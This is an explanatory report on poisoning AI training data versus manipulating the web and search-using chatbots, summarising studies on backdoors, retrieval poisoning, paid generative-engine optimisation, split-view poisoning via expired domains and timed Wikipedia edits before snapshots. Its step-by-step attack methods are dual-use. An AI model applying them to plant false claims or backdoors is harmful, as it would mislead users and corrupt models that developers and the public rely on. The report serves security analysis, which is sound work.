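# Poisoning AI training data compared with manipulating the open web

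## What AI models are trained on and what it means to poison that data

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants or alters training data so that an AI model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are vulnerable in principle because their developers train the underlying models largely on public web text. Anthropic, which makes Claude, acknowledges that text from anyone's personal website or blog post may end up in a model's training data.

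Planting falsehoods on the web for people to find is a much older practice than poisoning training data, and it still works. Whether training data is an easier target depends on how developers make a model and how much of a planted text remains at the end of that process.

### How developers train a model

A large language model is a program that predicts text in units called tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An English word averages about one and a third tokens. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs a huge body of text, mostly from the web, through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Nobody labels the sentences true or false at this stage, so the model becomes more likely to repeat a claim that appears often enough, even if it is false.

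Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. Preference training pushes the model towards the better of two answers to the same question. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The sequence from collecting pages to the finished assistant is called the training pipeline.

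Commercial developers publish little about their data. One of the fullest public accounts is *Olmo 3* (2025), in which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues describe an open model from the Allen Institute for AI and release the data and code for every stage of its training. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen maths, code and question answering. A short stage on long documents came next, followed by post-training. For the larger version, everything before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

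Olmo 3's midtraining mix suggests that strangers' text also enters after the start of training, and that developers don't write or vet everything added later. About 22.5 percent of the mix came from a high-quality selection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and another 5.9 percent consisted of synthetic questions and answers derived from Reddit. A forum post can therefore reappear late in training in a different form.

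### From web page to training text

A crawler fetches pages by following links. Many developers start from Common Crawl's periodic releases, and some run their own crawlers. Site owners can use a file named robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it. After the crawl, an extraction program strips out menus, advertisements and formatting and keeps what looks like the main text.

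Next, developers filter the pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, ran test pages through the filters that Olmo 3's developers used. Simple rules discard pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, or that come from blocked addresses. A language filter keeps only pages it rates as more than 65 percent likely to be in English. A small classifier then scores quality, typically by resemblance to Wikipedia or to teaching material, and the pass mark varies by topic. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, which should make the crudest approach, publishing one page thousands of times, less effective. But deduplication made no difference when Graf and colleagues simulated comments planted on many existing pages.

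Processing can remove much of the collected data. For one part of Olmo 3's data, Ettinger and colleagues crawled 238 million academic PDFs. Text extraction and some early checks, including one for search-engine spam, left 160 million. Deduplication cut that to 156 million, removing private information cut it to 148 million, and further rules cut it to 108 million, less than half of the original total.

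Developers choose how much of the surviving text to take from each topic, and they may repeat the documents they rate highest. In one example from the Olmo 3 paper, the lowest-rated 40 percent of a topic's pages are left out and the top 5 percent are included seven times. A planted page that scores well could be repeated in the same way.

None of these filters checks whether a text is true. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined a service that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers faulty text and code. About two thirds of its code samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. Even so, 93.6 percent of the samples passed a public code-filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0 percent of genuine code. Private laboratories may filter more strictly, but outsiders have no good way to find out.

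### Two routes from a page to an answer

A web page can influence a chatbot through the model's weights, if the page was in the training data, or through live search. In live search, the chatbot fetches documents that match the user's question, adds them to the prompt, and generates an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) explains that it gives a model access to outside knowledge without retraining.

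People often confuse poisoning training data with manipulating the open web. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, in a contest he had invented. He recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that both ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) introduced the episode with the words "All it takes to poison AI training data is to create a website".

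The timing suggests live search, since nobody pretrains and releases a large model in a day. Germain also found that when he edited the page to deny that it was satire, the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously for a while, which makes sense only if they were retrieving the current version. He had also picked a data void, a topic with so little reliable material that a few planted pages dominate the results.

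The same page would take much longer to reach a model's weights, because a crawler would have to find it, the filters would have to pass it, and a developer would have to train and release a new model on that crawl. Olmo 3's developers, for example, described the model in December 2025, but its training data included Wikipedia text from March 2023 and PDFs collected up to December 2024. By the time a crawler reached Germain's page, it would also have found the news stories explaining that he had made it all up. His experiment is good evidence about live search but provides almost no evidence about training.

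### Backdoors, trigger-free poisoning and two ways of counting

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch and planted four behaviours in them that illustrate the main varieties of poisoning. Three were backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A trigger can be a word, a string of characters or a situation. One backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish, another to make it repeat its confidential instructions and the third to make it comply with harmful requests. The trigger could come from the user or from a web page that the chatbot fetches.

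The fourth attack had no trigger. The researchers tried to make models produce answers that favored one brand of printer over another, or that listed the Yangtze as longer than the Nile, for every user who asked. Someone who wants to change what the public hears will usually need this kind of poisoning, because ordinary users do not type secret strings. Results about backdoors do not necessarily apply to attacks without triggers.

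The poison rate is the number of poisoned tokens divided by the total number of training tokens. At Olmo 3's scale of 5.9 trillion tokens, a rate of 0.1 percent means 5.9 billion tokens of attacker's text, and 0.001 percent means 59 million. The planted comments in the tests by Graf and colleagues averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so reaching the lower rate would take more than a million of them in the final training set. Counting poisoned documents instead of tokens can give a higher rate, because a 2,000-word article with one such comment underneath counts as poisoned even though the comment makes up less than 2 percent of its words.

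The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. It needs to be compared with the rate for an unpoisoned model. In the brand comparisons, Zhang and colleagues counted a success when the model gave a higher probability to the sentence favouring the planted brand than to the opposite sentence. An unpoisoned model will pass that test about half the time by chance. On a similar measure, the unpoisoned models that Graf and colleagues trained scored between 51 and 57 percent. A rate of 60 percent would therefore be a small effect on these tests but a large one on a gibberish test, where an unpoisoned model scores near zero.

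### Who could plant the data

The weakest attacker is an outsider who can only publish. Graf and colleagues describe someone with an ordinary web user's access, who cannot see the developer's data, code or weights and does not know which pages a crawler will visit. This attacker can still run publicly released filters on a draft to see whether it would pass. The chance of influencing the model still depends on decisions by site owners, archives and developers.

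Data suppliers have much more direct access to training data. Publishers license their archives to AI companies, contractors write example conversations and rate answers, and volunteers maintain public datasets. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $250 million over five years for a licensing deal between OpenAI and News Corp. Suppliers know that the developer wants their material, so they have much less doubt about whether it will be used in training.

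An insider, or an intruder with an insider's access, can change the data, the filters or the post-training itself. Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider tampering with post-training data more potent than poisoning pretraining data but less practical, because companies often check the smaller post-training datasets by hand. A developer that deliberately slants its own model is not attacking the pipeline. This may be the case with the Chinese model DeepSeek, which Sadeddine and colleagues point out repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan.

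### Is a training pipeline easier to steer than the web?

This report examines the claim that targeted insertion can steer a training pipeline more easily than anyone can steer the internet at large. The claim is close to obvious for an insider but harder to judge for an outsider, and the outsider case matters more to most people who worry about planted text.

There are decent reasons to take the claim seriously. One model may serve millions of people. Sadeddine and colleagues observe that a training run also takes in repetitive or plainly fabricated text that a human reader would give up on. A chatbot's user gets one answer, while a search engine's user can pick another result. In one set of experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. However, the filters, the later training and the attacker's ignorance of what the developer will collect all count against the claim.

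A fair comparison holds the goal constant, such as getting more people to hear a particular false claim. It also counts misleading a chatbot through live search as manipulating the open web, because this doesn't change the model's weights. Some publishers may not care whether their material reaches people through training or search. LLM grooming, the bulk publication of material so that language models will repeat it, could work through both, and researchers have suspected the pro-Kremlin Pravda network of websites of attempting it.

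"Easier" can mean several things, so this comparison uses seven measures to distinguish them. Germain's hot-dog page is a baseline for the open web, but a weak one, because hardly anyone else had written about the subject.

| Measure | What to compare | The hot-dog page, through live search |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Money, labour and access needed | 20 minutes of writing on an existing site |
| Certainty of effect | How often an attempt works | Worked on ChatGPT and Google, failed on Claude |
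| Delay | Time from planting to first effect | Less than 24 hours |
| Reach | How many people meet the claim | Only those who asked about the subject |
| Durability | How long the effect lasts | Depends on what search finds later |
| Visibility | How easily others notice the planting | Anyone could read the page |
| Ease of correction | Work needed to undo it | New coverage could change the answer |

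This kind of manipulation does not always work. A Business Insider reporter published a rival page that put her first, but the answers did not change. Germain guesses that his BBC article and other people's posts had given his claim more weight in search. Gizmodo later got ChatGPT to mention Germain's title, but the answer attributed it to a single misleading or humorous source and linked to the follow-up reports, a change that did not require retraining the model.

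For an attacker, planted training data could be harder to detect and last longer than manipulated web pages. In the gibberish experiment by Zhang and colleagues, poisoned models behaved like clean ones whenever the trigger was absent, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor. Graf and colleagues warn that undoing the damage may require retraining the model from scratch. Olmo 3's developers estimate that the full training run for its larger model cost $2.75 million, and the biggest commercial models cost far more.

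### The questions an assessor asks

To change answers through the weights, a planted text has to pass a series of hurdles, and failure at any one of them is enough to stop it. Few experiments test them all. Zhang and colleagues placed their poison directly in the training set, which assumes the first two hurdles away, and Anthropic itself considers getting the text included to be the attacker's main difficulty. A person judging how exposed a model is can take the hurdles in order:

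1. Can the text get in? The attacker needs a page that accepts it, and the crawler has to collect that page, or a supplier has to deliver the text directly.
2. Does it survive filtering? Extraction may drop the planted passage even when the page around it stays, and a quality filter may discard the whole page.
3. Is there enough of it? The answer may turn on the number of poisoned documents, on their share of the tokens, or on how much honest text covers the same subject.
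4. Does it outlast later training? An effect in a freshly pretrained model can fade once the developer has turned that model into an assistant.
5. Does it change real answers? A small shift in probabilities may never show in what a user reads, and a chatbot with live search may draw its answer from fetched pages anyway.

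## How the open web is manipulated, for people and for chatbots that search it

Search spam is almost as old as search engines, and spammers have long had cheap ways to get a page in front of readers. They can now also target chatbots with live search, but a planted page then has to get past a program that picks the sources and writes the answer. In tests during 2026, this was often easy when the subject was new and much harder when other people had already written about it.

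### Raising a page in search results

Search engines rank pages partly by the links that point to them, on the theory that people link to things they find useful. Anyone who can manufacture links can therefore make a page look more widely recommended than it is. Google's search spam policies list the usual methods. Spammers pay for links, send free products to reviewers who will link back, or run programs that scatter links through forum comments and directories. Groups of sites also agree to link to one another.

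Other methods exploit a reputation someone else built. A spammer can buy the expired web address of a defunct organisation and use its standing. Google's examples include casino pages on what used to be an elementary school's site. A spammer can also pay an established site to host a page, or break into one and add pages without the owner's knowledge. Language models also now let one person generate thousands of pages, each aimed at a slightly different search.

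Google's main defence is to rank offending sites lower or remove them from results. An automated system called SpamBrain detects much of the spam, and human reviewers can also impose penalties. In its guidance on spam updates, Google tells site owners that recovery depends on its systems detecting, over a period of months, that a site now complies. Someone who buys links can therefore lose the position they paid for at the next update. They also compete for it with rival pages, some of whose owners buy links too.

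### Bots, Wikipedia edits and data voids

Social bots are social media accounts run by software, usually in networks that pose as unconnected people. The operator pays for accounts, posts, and fake likes and shares, hoping to make a view look popular or to get a platform's recommendation system to spread it. Platforms look for and remove accounts that act in coordination. A network also needs human followers, because bots that only follow one another don't change anyone's mind.

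Covert editing of Wikipedia takes more patience than money. An editor with a hidden client builds up an account with ordinary work, then makes changes that look routine and cites sources other editors will accept. Wikipedia's terms of use require paid editors to say who is paying them, but a dishonest editor can ignore the rule. The main protection is that volunteers watch recent changes, every edit stays in a public history, and anyone can reverse one in seconds. A false claim may last minutes in a busy article and years in an obscure one. (Even a short-lived edit can matter if it coincides with the copying of Wikipedia for a dataset.)

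Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd's report "Data Voids", published by the research institute Data & Society (2019), describes search queries for which few good pages exist. A search engine returns something for almost any query, so poor pages come first when good ones are scarce. This happens in the first hours of a news event, before reporters have published much, and with new phrases. A campaigner can coin a term, publish pages that use it, and then spread the term so that people look it up and find only those pages.

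Filling a void takes little effort, but the attacker also needs people to search for the subject. Google's record of searches for hot-dog-eating technology journalists is a flat line, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Hardly anyone was therefore likely to find Thomas Germain's hoax by searching. Once a subject attracts interest, journalists and experts tend to write about it, which closes the void.

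### How far manipulation moves people

It is easier to measure whether people see a page than whether it changes their minds. *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect*, by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015), reports some of the largest effects on opinion, from five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants gave their views on the candidates before and after using a mock search engine whose rankings favoured one candidate or neither. Biased rankings could raise the number of people who preferred the promoted candidate by 20 percent or more. This increase is relative, so a candidate with 50 supporters in a group of 100 would gain about ten.

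Amit Singhal, then head of Google Search, objected in Politico that Google had never re-ranked results to sway its users. That answers the charge against Google, but a more important problem is that outsiders have less control over search results than the experimenters did. Epstein and Robertson controlled every result on the page, while someone who buys links can move a few pages but leaves the opponents' pages where they are. The experiments also measured opinions immediately after a single session, whereas real voters have weeks to hear other information.

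Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian influence accounts on Twitter and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. For their paper in *Nature Communications*, they surveyed about 1,500 Americans before the 2016 election and matched their answers to the posts they could have seen from those accounts. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and most of it went to people who already identified strongly as Republicans. A survey of this size could miss a small effect, and it covers only one platform and one campaign. The result is still a reason not to judge a campaign by the number of posts it produces.

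In five experiments reported in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (Kevin Aslett and colleagues, 2024), searching the web for information about recent false news stories made people more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources, as one would expect if they had run into a data void.

### How a planted page gets into a chatbot's answer

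A chatbot with live search first decides whether to search and, if so, turns the question into search queries. It ranks the pages it fetches by relevance and credibility, then adds only the top few to the model's context, the text the model can read while it writes. The answer cites some of those pages.

A planted page can fail at any of these steps. It may be missing from the index or rank too low to reach the model. The model may read it but not use it, or cite it without repeating its main claim. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a review of 45 studies, treats these outcomes separately because a change that helps at one step can hurt at another. For example, some rewrites meant to win citations make a page harder to retrieve.

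A website can be cited in Google's AI Overviews without ranking well in ordinary search. These are the summaries Google shows with its search results, and they reach more than two billion users. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu and Iqbal (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. Nearly 30 percent of the websites cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of results shown with them. The cited sites were more credible than the first-page results, so this difference isn't evidence that Google's AI picks sources carelessly. But an attacker can't use search rankings to predict which pages the AI will use.

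AI search engines also change which sources they cite from one attempt to the next. Martinez describes a 45-day audit of four AI search engines that compared the sources each cited on different days. On a scale where 1 means identical lists and 0 means no overlap, the scores were about 0.34 to 0.42. Repeating the same question within 24 hours gave similar scores. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of whether a planted page works.

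### Experiments that skip the search step

Many of the striking numbers in this area come from experiments that guarantee that the planted text is in the system. In the best known, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds texts to the database that a chatbot searches. Each text must resemble the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and must then lead the model to give the false answer. With five planted texts per question, in a database of millions, the attack succeeded 90 percent of the time.

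Five texts among a million are 0.0005 percent of the database, but this share is a poor measure of the danger because the model reads only what the system retrieves for each question. If the system retrieves five texts, five good forgeries can push out everything else. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) criticizes PoisonedRAG for being effective only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. This is easy to achieve when the database holds one correct page on a subject, but difficult when it holds hundreds that match the question equally well.

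The experiment also assumes the attacker can write to the database, which is realistic for a company wiki or a support forum. On the open web, the attacker must first get the texts indexed and ranked, and PoisonedRAG's success rate doesn't account for the chance that this fails.

The same gap affects a popular claim about generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or placing web content so that AI systems feature it more prominently in their answers. Marketers often say GEO can raise a page's visibility by "up to 40 percent", a figure Martinez traces to the paper that introduced the term. Its researchers gave an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, the top five Google results for each query and rewrote one of them. Adding quotations to a page raised its share of the answer, measured with more weight on earlier passages, from 19.3 to 27.2 percent. This is a relative gain of about 41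 percent for a page the model was certain to read.

In that paper, repeating keywords, an old search-engine trick, reduced a page's share to 17.7 percent. The five pages' shares had to add up to 100 percent, so any page's gain came at the others' expense. When the researchers added citations to a page's text, the fifth-ranked page gained 115 percent while the first-ranked page lost 30 percent, so the technique mainly helped low-ranked pages. Across the 45 studies, Martinez found no technique that had a stable, lasting effect across several platforms on whether AI systems find a page.

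*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) came closer to real conditions by testing commercial AI search products. The researchers published pages with text designed to make the model favour one product over its competitors. But they controlled all the adversarial pages in the test and studied only what happened after the model received the text. They acknowledge that a complete attack would also require ordinary search-engine optimisation.

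### Tests on live chatbots

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process, from publishing an article to getting an AI search answer. Without special access, they opened accounts on public websites, posted articles and asked ten AI search services about them. The services were ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese ones.

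The researchers first looked at where each service gets its information. In March 2026 they asked all ten the same 120 questions and recorded 17,211 citations. Each service had its own set of sites that it cited repeatedly. The 20 most-cited sites accounted for 71 percent of the citations on Wenxin, Baidu's chatbot, and 21 percent on DeepSeek. Many of these sites accept posts from the public. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of a service's ten most-cited sites. The researchers then tried to post on 22 such platforms. Fifteen had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting, and 18 reviewed posts within minutes or showed no visible delay. Reddit was harder, because it restricts accounts without a record of well-received posts and its communities delete posts aggressively.

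In April the researchers published 27 articles on nine platforms that the services already cited often. A third of the articles described a concept the researchers had invented, a third argued for an opinion on a subject people already discussed, and a third promoted an invented product. Each contained distinctive details, such as a made-up number, that the researchers could look for in the services' answers. The percentages below cover only services that cited an article within a week, starting from the day each service first cited it.

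| Subject of the articles | Services that cited them, out of 10 | Answers that cited them | Answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

These percentages overstate the attack's overall success because they exclude the services and days on which it had no effect. Over the full week, 17.5 percent of all 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5 percent repeated a planted detail.

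The gap between the first two rows fits the idea of a data void, in which planted articles do best when nothing else answers the question. The invented product complicates this explanation, because nobody had written about it before either, yet its details seldom appeared. One likely reason is that the questions were about what to buy, so established products could appear in the answer instead. Liu and colleagues caution that the subject, the amount of competition and the type of question all changed together, so they can't say which mattered most.

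Citation was also a poor sign of influence. Once Perplexity started citing the articles about the invented concept, it cited them in 37 percent of its answers but never repeated a planted detail. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, repeated a planted detail in 66 percent of its answers, and ChatGPT did so in 10 percent. DeepSeek neither cited the articles nor repeated anything from them.

The result for invented subjects held up in a larger test. Liu and colleagues made up ten more, including foods, places and forms of entertainment, and published just three posts about each. For nine of the ten, at least one service repeated a planted detail, and 29 percent of the 2,100 answers contained one.

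The choice of site strongly affected whether the services picked up an article. The researchers wrote matching pairs of articles about little-known places and put one of each pair on a site that the services often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the favoured site always appeared first. The most successful of the less favoured sites needed 20 posts before any service picked one up. A self-hosted WordPress site had 40 posts and no citations after a week. Germain's page was also on a personal site, but it had no competing pages.

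The press has reported more consequential examples, though with weaker controls. Gizmodo, drawing on Germain's reporting, describes a cannabis gummy brand that got AI systems to repeat its false claim that the product has no side effects. When asked about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for gold retirement accounts, AI systems gave answers taken from the companies' own press releases. People who make these searches are about to spend money or take a drug, so the potential harm is much greater than in the hot dog example. But nobody recorded the answers before and after publication, so the examples don't show how often such attempts fail.

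### What buyers pay for

Companies already sell this service. Liu and colleagues found 13 GEO providers, with English-language services advertised at $29 to $2,500 a month. Most offered to monitor a client's appearances in AI answers and to write or rewrite content. A few also offered to distribute the content across public platforms. No outsider has verified the client numbers and results that the providers reported.

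To see what a small budget would buy, the researchers paid one Chinese provider $14 to promote an invented scientific technique. Within 28 minutes of confirming payment, the provider had published 13 posts on five platforms. When the researchers checked an hour later, the chatbot Doubao was citing one of the posts and repeating its invented details. A single purchase on a subject with no competing pages can't establish a success rate, but it does show that a buyer needs neither technical skill nor their own accounts.

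Governments are paying for similar work on a much larger scale. Clock Tower X, a consultancy run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered in the United States as a foreign agent for Israel in September 2025. Sludge (2025) reported that its contract was worth $6 million and ran to the end of the year, with the public relations firm Havas acting as intermediary. According to Responsible Statecraft, the contract called for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* found that Clock Tower X has since set up at least 11 websites. Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that he was using them to influence search results and chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. A more recent contract provided another $6 million and a $3 million advertising budget.

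The contract clause doesn't specify whether the websites should influence chatbots through training or live search, and it doesn't put a price on that influence. At least 80 percent of the content under the original contract was for young audiences on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, and the firm also had to deliver 50 million advertising impressions a month. The contract's value is therefore a poor guide to the cost of changing a chatbot's answer.

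In the only public test of the campaign's effect on chatbots, the Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the 11 websites. The test was informal, and a model might use a page without citing it, but the result fits the pattern Liu and colleagues found. The websites were new, and thousands of established outlets were publishing about the same war every day. Russia's Pravda network faces the same competition, and researchers have run larger audits of how often chatbots repeat its claims.

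Clock Tower X was also unusually easy to identify. The firm discloses on its websites that they operate on behalf of Israel. American law also requires it to file its contracts with the Justice Department, whereas a covert campaign would leave no such records.

### Fixes, and what the route offers an attacker

On May 15, 2026, Google clarified that its spam rules apply to AI answers in Search (PPC Land, 2026). According to Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, the earlier definition of spam covered attempts to make content rank highly, and the new one adds attempts to manipulate AI responses. Google says it was already enforcing these rules, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Liu and colleagues ran their main publication test in April, before the clarification, so their results can't show whether enforcement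 has improved since. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it regularly reviews cases in which Claude shows users low-quality sources and works to make them rarer.

Individual answers can change quickly. When Gizmodo repeated Germain's question, Google's AI Overview no longer named him, and its answer was that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. Google might have intervened, or its system might have retrieved the articles about the hoax.

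The attacker benefits from the same speed. In the Fudan tests, Doubao cited the articles about the invented concept on the first day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. An attacker can check the answers daily, see what worked and revise the posts. Someone who poisons training data gets no such feedback until the next model comes out.

A deleted article can keep affecting chatbots' answers for days. Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles on the eleventh day and kept asking questions. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the invented concept on the fifteenth day, when monitoring ended. This is probably because the services keep stored copies of pages and update them on their own schedule. A correction may take days or longer, and it depends on the AI company as well as the website.

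The planted material stays public, and chatbot answers that cite it link straight to it. Investigators can look for near-identical posts that appear on several sites within minutes, or for accounts that suddenly change subject. The accounts behind the $14 purchase had posted about various unrelated businesses. These signs can reveal a campaign but rarely show who paid for it, because a paid post can look the same as an enthusiast's.

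Publishing more articles brings more citations, with diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues put between one and 20 articles about each of a group of similar invented subjects on the Chinese media site Sohu. The subject with one article received 24 citations, and the subject with 20 received 128, about five times as many. Nobody else was writing about any of these subjects. On a contested subject, the attacker's pages have to compete with everyone else's each time a user asks a question, so the attacker has to keep publishing to maintain the effect.

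## Where outsiders can alter known training sources

An attacker who publishes a page and hopes that a developer collects it is relying largely on chance to get it into the training data. The attacker is more likely to succeed by finding a source that developers already use and that outsiders can change. Someone assessing a model can look for the same kind of source, starting with what the developer has published about its data. For each source, the assessor needs to know who can change the content and when the developer copies it, because a change matters only if it is in place at that moment.

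*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an attacker could alter the data in ten popular datasets. Most earlier research had assumed this was possible and studied the effects. The paper considers an attacker who has little money and no inside knowledge, but can read the public list of sources from which a dataset is built.

### Buying the addresses behind an image dataset

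The largest image datasets are expensive to store and risky to republish under copyright and privacy law, so their maintainers usually publish a list of web addresses with captions instead of the pictures. One such list, LAION-5B, has five billion entries, and the pictures would fill several hundred terabytes. Anyone who wants to train on it runs a program that downloads whatever is at each address.

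Split-view poisoning exploits the time between the maintainer's visit and the developer's:

1. The maintainer finds a harmless picture on a website and adds its address and caption to the list.
2. The website's owner stops paying for the domain name, and the registration lapses.
3. The attacker buys the domain and puts a different picture at the old address.
4. A developer downloads the dataset and receives the attacker's picture with the original caption.

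The attacker doesn't need to know when the developer will come, because the domain's new owner controls every download from then on.

To estimate the cost, Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in the datasets, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale, left out those that speculators already held, and ranked the rest by pictures per dollar. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 percent of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 pictures) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

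| Dataset | Released | Pictures | Share on expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 | Full downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |

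Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but a new one can be vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would already have been enough to buy expired domains hosting 0.1 percent of its images. Its maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect the images, and some domains had lapsed in the meantime.

The researchers also tested whether so few pictures could do any harm. They replaced pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a model that matches pictures with captions. For each of ten targets, they swapped 1,000 pictures, or about 0.00025 percent of the dataset. For example, to make the model mistake an unrelated picture for an apple, they paired that picture with 1,000 captions that already contained the word "apple". The attack worked for six of the ten targets. In a second test, they got a safety filter to classify nine of ten harmless pictures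 as unsafe.

These attacks would have cost more than $60, which covers only the cheapest pictures. Producing a particular effect requires pictures with suitable captions, so the researchers budgeted $1,000 for the domains.

Split-view poisoning of these datasets can corrupt what a model learns about pictures, but it can't add false text because the buyer of a domain can't edit the captions. This is its main limitation as a way to put false claims into a chatbot's answers. If a text dataset were distributed as a list of addresses, a buyer could change the words as well. Common Crawl and Wikipedia distribute the text itself, so buying a domain doesn't change the pages that Common Crawl has already archived.

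### Measuring real downloads

The attack affects only people who download a dataset after the attacker has bought the domains. Many of these datasets were years old, and developers might have been reusing existing copies. To check whether people were still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, three that hosted the most pictures and three chosen at random, and recorded every request to them for a year, starting in August 2022.

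The researchers' domains received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers. The researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 percent of the listed pictures on their domains, including at least one from each of the six domains. At least half of the visitor's requests to those domains also had to be for listed pictures. For CC-3M, 64 of the 2,401 IP addresses that visited each month met these criteria. These visitors also tended to request the pictures in the order of the published list. Since that order is random, the match is hard to explain unless they were working through the list.

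Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They sent every visitor an error message instead of a picture. In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, the slides for a talk about the research, Carlini told anyone who had downloaded the datasets in that period, "you have trusted me not to poison you". No one can tell from the logs who these people were or whether they trained anything important, so the count isn't a measure of how many widely used models the attack could have reached.

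The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. In CC-3M they found one domain with a new owner and new pictures, which were advertisements. In LAION-400M, about three quarters of the domains had at least one picture that had changed since the dataset's release. They checked a few thousand of these domains and found nothing malicious, though a sample of that size could easily have missed a small attack.

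### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Volunteers often undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, so vandalism at a random moment is unlikely to affect a training set. But Wikipedia's rules forbid developers from crawling the live site. Its operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, instead offers them periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. In a frontrunning attack, someone edits an article shortly before the snapshot process copies it. The snapshot keeps the false version even if editors undo the change ten minutes later.

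The attacker has to know when the process will reach a particular article. In 2022, Wikimedia started a snapshot of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month and published its progress live. The process divided the articles among several programs running in parallel. Each program copied its share in order of article number, and the whole job took nearly a day. The pace hardly changed from one snapshot to the next, so the attacker could use a simple formula:

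*expected copying time = start of this snapshot + (article's previous copying time − start of previous snapshot)*

If the process reached an article seven hours after the last snapshot began, it should reach it about seven hours into the next one.

Wikimedia didn't publish the previous copying times, but Carlini and colleagues worked them out from the public edit history. The program must have copied an article between the last edit that appears in the snapshot and the first edit that doesn't. Those two edits may be days apart, so the researchers narrowed the range by using other articles in the same queue. If the snapshot includes an edit made to one article at 7:10, the program must have copied every later article in the queue after 7:10. If the snapshot is missing an edit made at 7:40 to an article further down, the program had already copied that article and every article before it by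 7:40.

This method estimated the previous copying time to within 27 minutes on average. Predicting the next one added an error of up to about 30 minutes in most cases, mainly because the process sped up slightly each time. An attacker could therefore predict the next copying time to within about an hour.

### How the researchers reached 6.5 percent

The researchers wanted to know how long a bad edit to Wikipedia usually lasts, but considered it unethical to vandalise the site to find out. Instead, they examined real edits from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reversions by the words editors typically use when they undo something, and assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it. On this measure, editors undid about half of the bad edits within five minutes, but about 32 percent lasted more than an hour.

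An attacker's edit fails if it comes after the program has copied the article, or so early that someone undoes it first. Carlini and colleagues therefore required each edit to come before the earliest time the article might be copied and to survive until the latest. For each article, they multiplied the probabilities of meeting these two conditions, then averaged the results over all articles. They repeated the calculation for different lead times, and the best one gave an average of 6.5 percent.

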